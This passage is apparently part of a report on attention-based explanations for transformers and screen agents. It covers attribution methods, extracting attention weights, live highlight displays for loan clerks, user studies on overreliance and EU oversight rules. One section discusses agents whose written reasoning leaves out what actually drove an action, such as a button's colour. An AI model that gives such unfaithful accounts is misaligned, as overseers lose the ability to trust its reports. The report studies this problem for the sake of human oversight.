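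*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the equal split. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives half the relevance, 12, and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. In both cases the output is the same, and setting any one input to zero lowers it by 24. But the explanation changes with the order of multiplication, which a user doesn't see or care about.

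They also compared both methods with the effect of removing one word at a time from BERT's input. Ali and colleagues' simpler rule, which holds the weights constant, matched these effects more closely, especially in the middle and later layers, although AttnLRP had done better on earlier tests that insert or delete inputs. The simpler rule therefore seems the better choice for a highlight meant to show what would happen without a given input.

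### Learning which heads to use

Some attention heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the field-goal distances in the article, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the heads mixes the useful head's weights with those of the rest.

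Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for every head and scores each source s by

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

where Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the output. A source can be a word, a sentence or a document. Suppose one head gives a payment record 0.30 and a policy page 0.05, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.80. The average favours the policy page, 0.43 to 0.20. If the coefficients are 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the other, the payment record wins by 0.61 to 0.18.

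The coefficients come from removal experiments. For each training example, the software hides each source with probability one half, blocking attention to it in all layers, and records how likely the model still is to produce its original output. After 32 trials per example, training adjusts θ so that the summed scores of the remaining sources track those probabilities as closely as possible. The coefficients then stay fixed, and the software explains new outputs without further removals.

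Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five top-ranked sources and measuring how much the output's probability fell, and by correlating the predicted effects of random removals with the actual effects. AT2 beat both gradients and average attention. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new linear model to each output using at least 32 removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model on which average attention did badly. Average attention did quite well on Llama in tests by Jantsch and colleagues, so a builder can't assume that a result for one model carries over to another.

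Training on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining an output afterwards takes less than half the time of one run, whereas explaining it with 32 removals takes 32 runs. The training therefore saves computation overall after about 2,000 explanations, which an agent that takes 50 steps per loan case would reach in about 40 cases. The coefficients also transferred fairly well from a general set of instructions to specific tasks, so a bank might not need thousands of its own cases for training.

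AT2 adds up the sources' scores, so it misses interactions between them, such as when a refusal requires both a missed payment and a low income. The attention weights also reflect everything the model was processing at that moment. When "Approve" and "Refuse" are almost equally likely, heads may attend to evidence for both, and the score doesn't separate the two kinds of evidence.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that tests of this kind measure the probability of the original text, not whether the model completes its task correctly. Removing a policy page might make an agent's exact wording less likely without changing which button it clicks. AT2 can explain any part of an output, so it is better to apply it to the action alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers to questions, so it still needs a removal test on screenshots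 before anyone relies on it for a screen agent.

### When attention chooses the click

In some screen agents, attention does more than pass information along. Most agents write the position of a click as text, such as x = 0.125 and y = 0.23. *GUI-Actor* (2025) instead writes a special token into its command and compares that token's vector z with a vector zᵢ for each patch of the screenshot:

aᵢ = softmax(zᵀzᵢ / √d)

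Here d is the length of the vectors, and the patches with the largest weights aᵢ become candidates for the click. The model is trained to divide its attention equally among the patches that overlap the target. If the "Refuse" button covers four patches, each should get a weight of 0.25.

GUI-Actor's attention map accurately shows which locations the model proposed, but not always where the agent clicked, because GUI-Actor can add a verifier, a smaller model that checks up to 20 candidates in order of attention weight. The software draws a red circle on each candidate, and the agent clicks the first one that the verifier accepts with enough confidence. The verifier raised the accuracy of one version from 40.7% to 44.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on dense professional screens. When a verifier is used, the display has to mark the click as well as the attention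 weights.

The attention map doesn't explain why the agent chose that button. If a missed payment at the top of the screen leads to a refusal, the attention should still peak on "Refuse" at the bottom, because training rewarded weight only on the button. In one test of 49 Windows tasks, GPT-4o planned each action and GUI-Actor only located the items, so the reason for an action was in a different model from the map. Finding a button is also a small part of deciding what to do. The pair completed six tasks (12.2%), and the two next-best systems completed five each, although the same version of GUI-Actor found the right item 88.3% of the time on ScreenSpot, an easier test of locating items.

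*GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) locates the target on the screen using attention heads that the language model already has. It adds an anchor token after the screenshot and the instruction, then averages that token's attention to the image patches over all the heads, giving more weight to heads that connect the instruction strongly to the screenshot. To set these weights, it picks the instruction tokens whose vectors most resemble the image patches and sums each head's attention from those tokens to the screenshot. In a smaller training run, the full design reached 43.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 37.5% for a plain combination of all the instruction tokens' attention. The final model reached 61.5%. The choice of heads matters in AT2 as well, but AT2 chooses them to predict the effect of a removal rather than to find a target.

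A correct click is also poor evidence of which parts of the screen the model used. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trained a screen agent in two ways and mapped the regions that influenced each version's choice. In one example, both versions clicked the correct checkmark, but their maps emphasised different regions.

In other agents, attention is only an internal quantity. *Learning, Reasoning, Refinement* (2025) averages the final-layer weights of a screen agent over all its heads and shows the result as a heatmap. With the paper's new component, attention falls on buttons and useful text instead of decoration, a pattern the paper calls human-like. This is evidence that the map is plausible, but the agent doesn't click where the map peaks, so the map lacks the guarantee that GUI-Actor's has. Averaging every head in the last layer can also cause the problems with sinks and mixed positions.

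### Getting hold of the weights

All these methods need values from inside the model. Companies that host models usually return the text, and sometimes its token probabilities, but not the attention weights. A bank using a hosted agent can still remove an input and rerun the step, but it can't compute attention rollout or train AT2. Displaying the attention of a similar open model would explain that model's behavior, not the hosted model's.

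A bank that runs an open model on its own computers faces another obstacle to getting the attention weights. Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, saves memory by computing the weights as it needs them and never storing the full matrix. For a step with 10,000 tokens of screenshot, text and history, the weights of 1,024 heads would fill about 205 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Ordinary attention code can return the weights, but it is slower and uses more memory.

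Explaining one action requires only the attention rows for that action, which take about 0.4 gigabytes for a command of 20 tokens. Zhou and colleagues run FlashAttention for most of the calculation and use ordinary attention only for the rows they need. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute the rows from saved hidden states, and their figure of less than half a run includes this recomputation. Rollout can't work from these rows alone because it multiplies the full attention matrices of every layer.

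### The agent's written reasoning

The thought that an agent writes before each action is much easier to obtain than an attention map, and it can state a reason directly. For example, "The applicant missed a payment, so I will click Refuse" identifies an input, the direction of its effect and the resulting action, which no attention map does. But the thought is more text from the same model, and the format doesn't force the click to depend on it.

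*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable sign of what the model relied on. It says the problem is worse in screen agents, which have to see, reason and act in close succession.

*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) offers a way to look for gaps between what affects an agent's choice and what its reasoning mentions. It changes the appearance of an item on a web page and measures how often the agent clicks the item and, separately, how often the reasoning mentions it. Suppose that colouring a button orange raises its share of clicks from 20% to 45%, while the agent's reasoning discusses only the price. The colour affected the choice, but the reasoning left it out. A mention wouldn't prove an effect either, since an agent can discuss an item that had no effect on its decision.

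Attention can help to check the reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to estimate which sentences of a model's reasoning its final answer depended on. The estimates again matched the effects of removing sentences about as well as those from the method that needs more computation. In the loan case, a tester could delete the sentence about the missed payment and see whether "Refuse" becomes less likely. If it doesn't, the click didn't depend on that sentence, but it may still have depended on the missed payment, which the agent can read on the screen. To test that directly, the tester could change the payment record and let the agent write a new thought.

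## Showing highlights to users while a task runs

A clerk supervising a loan run sees a new proposal after almost every event and may have only a few seconds to accept or stop it. A live display therefore has to reduce many weights to a few items the clerk recognises, without making those items look more important than the builder's tests can support.

### Turning weights into items on the screen

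*AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) presents an online tool for inspecting the attention of trained language models. The user loads a file of saved predictions and sees the text with a row of coloured cells beneath it for each attention head. Another view plots the weights along the text like a time series, and the user can choose how to summarise them across heads, such as by the mean or the maximum. A bar above the text shows the probability of each class. In one example, the model correctly classified a passage about homes and spending as business news, but gave politics almost as high a probability. A loan display should include a similar bar, because a clerk should treat a refusal with a probability of 0.51 differently from one with a probability of 0.98.

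The rows of heads are more useful to an engineer than to a clerk. When a display summarizes the heads' weights, the choice of summary can change which item comes first. Suppose one head out of twelve gives a missed payment a weight of 0.80 and the others give it 0.02, while all twelve give the applicant's address 0.15. Averaging the weights puts the address first, at 0.15 against about 0.09, but taking the maximum puts the missed payment first. The builder should use removal tests to choose the summary, then keep it fixed.

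AttViz also displays only each word's attention to itself, leaving out any attention it receives from other words. In most of the documents Škrlj and colleagues inspected, the first token stood out, as an attention sink would. The online version does not anonymise the text, so a bank would need a private installation for loan files.

The clerk's screen should show signed contributions if the model allows exact ones. Otherwise, it should show the results of reruns, and raw weights only when neither is ready in time.

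The software also has to combine the weights of individual words into a total for each field or document, and adding up raw weights favours long documents. Suppose a file has 300 tokens, of which a payslip takes up 200 with a weight of 0.003 each, and a credit score takes up two with a weight of 0.1 each. The totals are 0.6 for the payslip and 0.2 for the credit score. If all tokens had equal weights, the totals would be 0.67 and 0.0067, so the payslip received 0.9 times its equal share and the credit score 30 times. Showing this ratio beside the total keeps the payslip from seeming more important just because it is longer.

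Signed contributions are easier to combine because they already add up to the score, but they can cancel out. If a salary on a bank statement contributes +0.5 and an overdraft contributes −0.4, the statement's total is only 0.1. The clerk should be able to open the statement and see both entries.

### When to refresh and what to log

The highlight should change only when the model makes a new prediction. If a share price updates every second but the forecast updates every hour, a highlight redrawn with each price would no longer match the forecast it is meant to explain. When an input changes after the prediction, the screen should mark the prediction as out of date and keep the old highlight until the model runs again.

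While processing a loan application, the software should keep the proposed step and its highlight on screen together until the clerk accepts or stops the step. It can show attention weights or a mask almost immediately, then add the results of reruns as they finish. Before a step that can't be undone, such as sending a refusal letter, the software should wait for those results.

A reviewer who opens the case six months later needs more than a picture of the screen. For each step, the log should contain:

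- the inputs exactly as the model received them, with their times and sources (person, script or model)
- the model version and the probabilities of the main alternatives
- the weights and contributions of all the items, including those the screen left out
- the colour scale, cut-off and label that the clerk saw
- the results of any reruns, and what the clerk did and when.

With the exact inputs and model version, the reviewer can rerun the step with one field changed. The display settings matter because they can make the same weights look quite different to two clerks.

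### Monitoring changes in attention

Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, proposed highlighting how attention weights shift during a run, which a highlight drawn at the end doesn't show. They studied chats between airline customers and a virtual assistant. After each customer message, a network with attention over the messages decided whether to transfer the chat to a human representative. If it did, the representative saw the messages shaded by weight. In some chats the weights were nearly equal at the time of transfer, so the shading didn't help the representative.

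To detect this, they used perplexity, which measures how many items the attention is effectively spread over. For weights wᵢ on N messages,

H = Σᵢ wᵢ log₂(1/wᵢ)

α = N − 2ᴴ

where 2ᴴ is the perplexity. Equal weights give a perplexity of N, so α is 0. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give a perplexity of 2.59 and an α of 0.41. After inspecting random chats at several thresholds, Freeman and colleagues treated weights as uniform when α was 0.18 or less.

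For chats with uniform weights at the transfer, the software looks back for three kinds of change:

- **Attention switch:** adding a message turns uniform weights into uneven ones, or the reverse.
- **Context switch:** adding a message changes an earlier message's attention score by at least 0.095.
- **Variation switch:** a message's score changes by at least 0.124 on average with each later message.

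A message gets a third of the full colour for each kind of switch it triggers. The context and variation switches use the scores before the softmax. This avoids false alarms when a new message arrives, since adding a fourth message to three equally weighted ones lowers each weight from 0.33 to 0.25 even if their scores stay the same. But using raw scores can cause other false alarms, because raising them all by 0.1 would trigger context switches without changing any weight.

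The data contained 7,754 chats, of which 1,268 needed a transfer. Of these, 138 had uniform weights, and the network classified 85 of them correctly. Three reviewers gave the new shading an average score of 6 out of 10 for how well it marked the messages that led to the transfer. The shading took 0.9 milliseconds per chat, fast enough for live use.

In one chat, the shading highlighted a customer's fourth attempt to ask about a reservation. In another, the phrase "live animal embargos" appeared at two-thirds of the full colour. Freeman and colleagues suspect the network was reacting to the word "live", because customers who want a human often ask for a "live" representative. Shifts in attention may therefore help an engineer find a fault in the classifier.

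These ratings measure plausibility, because the reviewers judged whether they agreed with the shading. They didn't rate random shading, so a score of 6 is hard to interpret. Replacing uniform weights with a more striking picture is also risky, because the network may have weighted all the messages about equally. The new colours would then suggest a contrast that was absent from its final calculation. The newest message is often the one that triggered the decision, but the context and variation rules need later messages to compare it with. One of the published examples nevertheless gives the last message full colour, which the definitions don't explain.

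In a loan run, the same changes would be more useful as a history than as a highlight. The screen could show that the weight on a missed payment rose from 0.10 to 0.45 after the guarantor request, along with the probability of refusal before and after. If the probability also jumped, the clerk has a reason to open both events. If it stayed at 0.80, the shift in attention made no visible difference to the result.

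### How colour scaling misleads

Suppose a forecaster spreads its attention over the past 24 hours, with weights between 0.038 and 0.048. An equal share would be 0.042. Many displays give the lowest weight no colour and the highest weight full colour:

shade = (weight − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

| Hours | Weight | Shade | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | 0.048 | 100% | 1.15 |
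| Twelve other hours | 0.042 | 40% | 1.01 |
| Ten other hours | 0.041 | 30% | 0.98 |
| 4 a.m. | 0.038 | 0% | 0.91 |

On the screen, 3 p.m. looks decisive and 4 a.m. looks irrelevant, although their weights differ by only 0.01. Freeman and colleagues' α is about 0.02 here, well within the range they define as uniform. The scaling also gives the top item full colour at every step, so an analyst can't see when attention becomes more concentrated.

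A better scale uses multiples of an equal share and stays the same throughout the run. For instance, colour could begin at twice an equal share and reach full strength at ten times. None of the 24 hours would then be coloured, and the screen could show "No hour stands out". In the earlier volatility example, the day of the sharp rise had about fifty times an equal share and would still appear in full colour.

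Using α alone to decide when to show colours would be unreliable for long series. If half of 252 trading days have weights 5% above an equal share and the other half 5% below, α is about 0.3, which exceeds the 0.18 threshold even though no day stands out.

Removing small weights before drawing the picture can also exaggerate differences. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) discarded the lowest 80% of values from its attention maps, and illustrates how discarding 90% makes a map look crisper. An 80% cut to the 24 hours above would leave about five hours on the screen, four of them with practically the same weight as many of the hours removed. A display that uses a cut-off should show what share of the total weight remains visible.

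Even with a fair scale, people may misread colours. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that irrelevant factors affect how important a coloured word seems to readers. It explored two remedies: adjusting each word's colour to offset the expected error, and replacing colours with bar charts. Bars make exact comparisons easier, but the medical experts in a study described below found them less helpful than colours. One compromise is to use colour for the overview and show the number when the user selects an item.

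### What a user can do with a highlight

A highlight can lead a user to notice a wrong field, but the screen should also show the value and time the model received, such as "Share price 41.20, yesterday 09:05". The user can then recognise that price as stale even if the highlight is unfaithful. The highlight only helps the user decide where to look, and a tester can measure how well it does this by planting errors. Suppose the tester puts old prices into past forecasts and keeps 200 cases where the forecast changes noticeably. If the highlight includes the old price in 170 of them, and a random highlight of the same size includes it in 40, the highlight is a useful guide. It still misses 30 errors, so users should never treat the absence of a highlight as evidence that a field is correct.

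Users can reasonably stop the run whenever an important field is wrong, because the error is easy to correct before the letter goes out. To conclude that the refusal depended on that field, they need to rerun the task from the first step that used it, with the right value or, if that is unknown, several realistic ones.

A clerk may instead ask a colleague to check a case because the highlight looks odd, for example when a refusal appears to depend on a change of address. To justify this use, the builder needs evidence that the model is wrong more often when its highlights look odd. If it was wrong in 30% of past cases with odd highlights and 10% of the others, the check is probably worth a colleague's time. Akamatsu and Yamanaka's electricity model would fail this test, because the distance between the hour it attended to most and its forecast peak was almost unrelated to the forecast's error.

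The wording on the screen should match the test behind it.

| Label | What the builder needs first |
|---|---|
| "Weighted most" | The weights from the prediction on screen, combined by a fixed rule |
| "Added 0.40 to the refusal score" | A model whose contributions add up exactly to the score |
| "In tests of this step, changing the top item changed the result in 72 of 100 cases" | Removal tests on the deployed model, with random highlights for comparison |
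| "Needed for this result: the refusal changed in 18 of 20 reruns with other credit scores" | Reruns of this case with realistic replacements |
| "Enough for this result: the refusal stayed in 20 of 20 reruns with the other items replaced" | Reruns of this case that keep only the highlighted items |

In the first loan example, the payslip had the largest weight but contributed nothing to the score, so a label could accurately call it "weighted most" but not "main reason for refusal". Labels should use words such as "because" and "reason" only when a rerun supports them. They should also include the counts, since "needed" without "18 of 20" would hide the two reruns in which the refusal remained.

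### How people respond to highlights

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) assigned 180 students to nine groups and showed them how a network classified photographs of birds. One group saw only the predictions, and each of the other eight also saw explanations from a different method. The students then judged which images the network would classify correctly. Justified positive trust was the share of the network's correct predictions that a student expected to be correct, and justified negative trust was the share of its errors that a student expected to be errors. The reliance score combined the two, so a higher score meant a better understanding of when the network would succeed or fail.

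Five of the groups saw maps of important image regions, and their trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. Explanations based on named concepts, or on how the image would have to change to get a different answer, did significantly better than the maps. Students rated the maps 1.5 to 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness and the three alternatives 6.1 to 7.4.

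Akula and Zhu claim more in their title than their experiment can support. The maps they call "attention" come from LIME, relevance propagation and three other post-hoc methods, none of which displays a model's attention weights, so the results are a warning about coloured maps in general. They also don't print the trust and reliance scores, and with groups of about 20, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit.

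Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied highlights based on real attention weights in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by study type, with help from a language model. The highlights showed the model's final-layer attention as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words, and some articles had no highlights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of background colour at 2.58 out of 5 and bars at 1.75. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

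Background colour reduced reported mental demand from 46.1 to 37.2 on a workload questionnaire, but frustration was lowest with plain text, at 27.8 compared with 30.3. The study had only five experts and their ratings differed widely, so these results are weak grounds for choosing a design. It also measured how helpful the highlights seemed rather than whether they improved decisions.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did measure decisions, asking 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, which the researchers fixed at 80% accuracy, and in some conditions it also marked the relevant words. GPT-4 generated these marks as text, so they weren't attention weights either, but they looked like the highlights a clerk might see.

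| Group and display | Correct decisions | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 70.3% | 66.0% | 5.9 |
| Tutors, verdict and highlights | 70.7% | 65.4% | 11.1 |
| Online participants, verdict only | 74.2% | 75.5% | 6.9 |
| Online participants, verdict and highlights | 76.2% | 79.2% | 12.6 |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance, but nearly doubled the time per decision. Written reasons increased overreliance. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, partly because the tutors often rejected correct advice.

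*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is one of two studies that used loan decisions. Its 288 participants practised on eight applications and then decided eight more, with no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. Showing the importance of each feature, the explanation closest to an attention highlight, did not significantly improve accuracy. The estimated effect was positive (p = 0.035) but did not meet the study's threshold of 0.01. The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect, with high confidence multiplying the odds that participants followed the AI by about 3.4. A badly calibrated probability could therefore do more harm than a poor highlight.

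*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a model's predictions for cases from a Dutch loan log. The 179 participants each judged four cases, two with correct predictions and two with wrong ones, before and after seeing an explanation. LIME's feature importance lowered agreement with the model by 0.27 cases out of four, but did not significantly increase correct decisions. Counterfactuals, which describe changes to the application that would reverse the prediction, increased correct decisions by 0.31 out of four.

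Participants agreed with the model in more than three of the four cases on average, although it was right in only two. Chae and colleagues see this as overreliance. They told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although both groups used the same model. Before seeing explanations, people who heard the higher figure made fewer correct decisions. Counterfactuals mainly helped people who heard the lower figure. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without an explanation, so part of the improvement could come from having a second look.

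People liked counterfactuals least, even though these helped them most, so satisfaction is a poor way to choose a display. Users' experience matters too. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2022) found that process analysts with different knowledge of machine learning understood and used the same plots differently. A bank should test its labels on the clerks who will use them.

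A builder can easily apply the counterfactual result, because the reruns behind a "needed" label already produce a counterfactual. "With a credit score of 680, the model would approve" states a test result and gives the clerk something to check. The order of information may also help. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. A loan system could show the relevant documents first and reveal its proposed decision after the clerk has formed a view. None of these experiments tested attention weights in a live loan run or a financial forecast, so a builder would still have to compare such a display with plain predictions.

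### Transparency and oversight under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems, including their interfaces, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of overreliance, override a result and stop the system safely. The Act also requires record keeping and transparency, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For creditworthiness assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, to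 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt. Article 14 does not require attention weights. A log of them could form part of a bank's records, and highlights with tested labels could help staff interpret the output. But the log would not show that staff can override or stop the system, and untested highlights could encourage overreliance.
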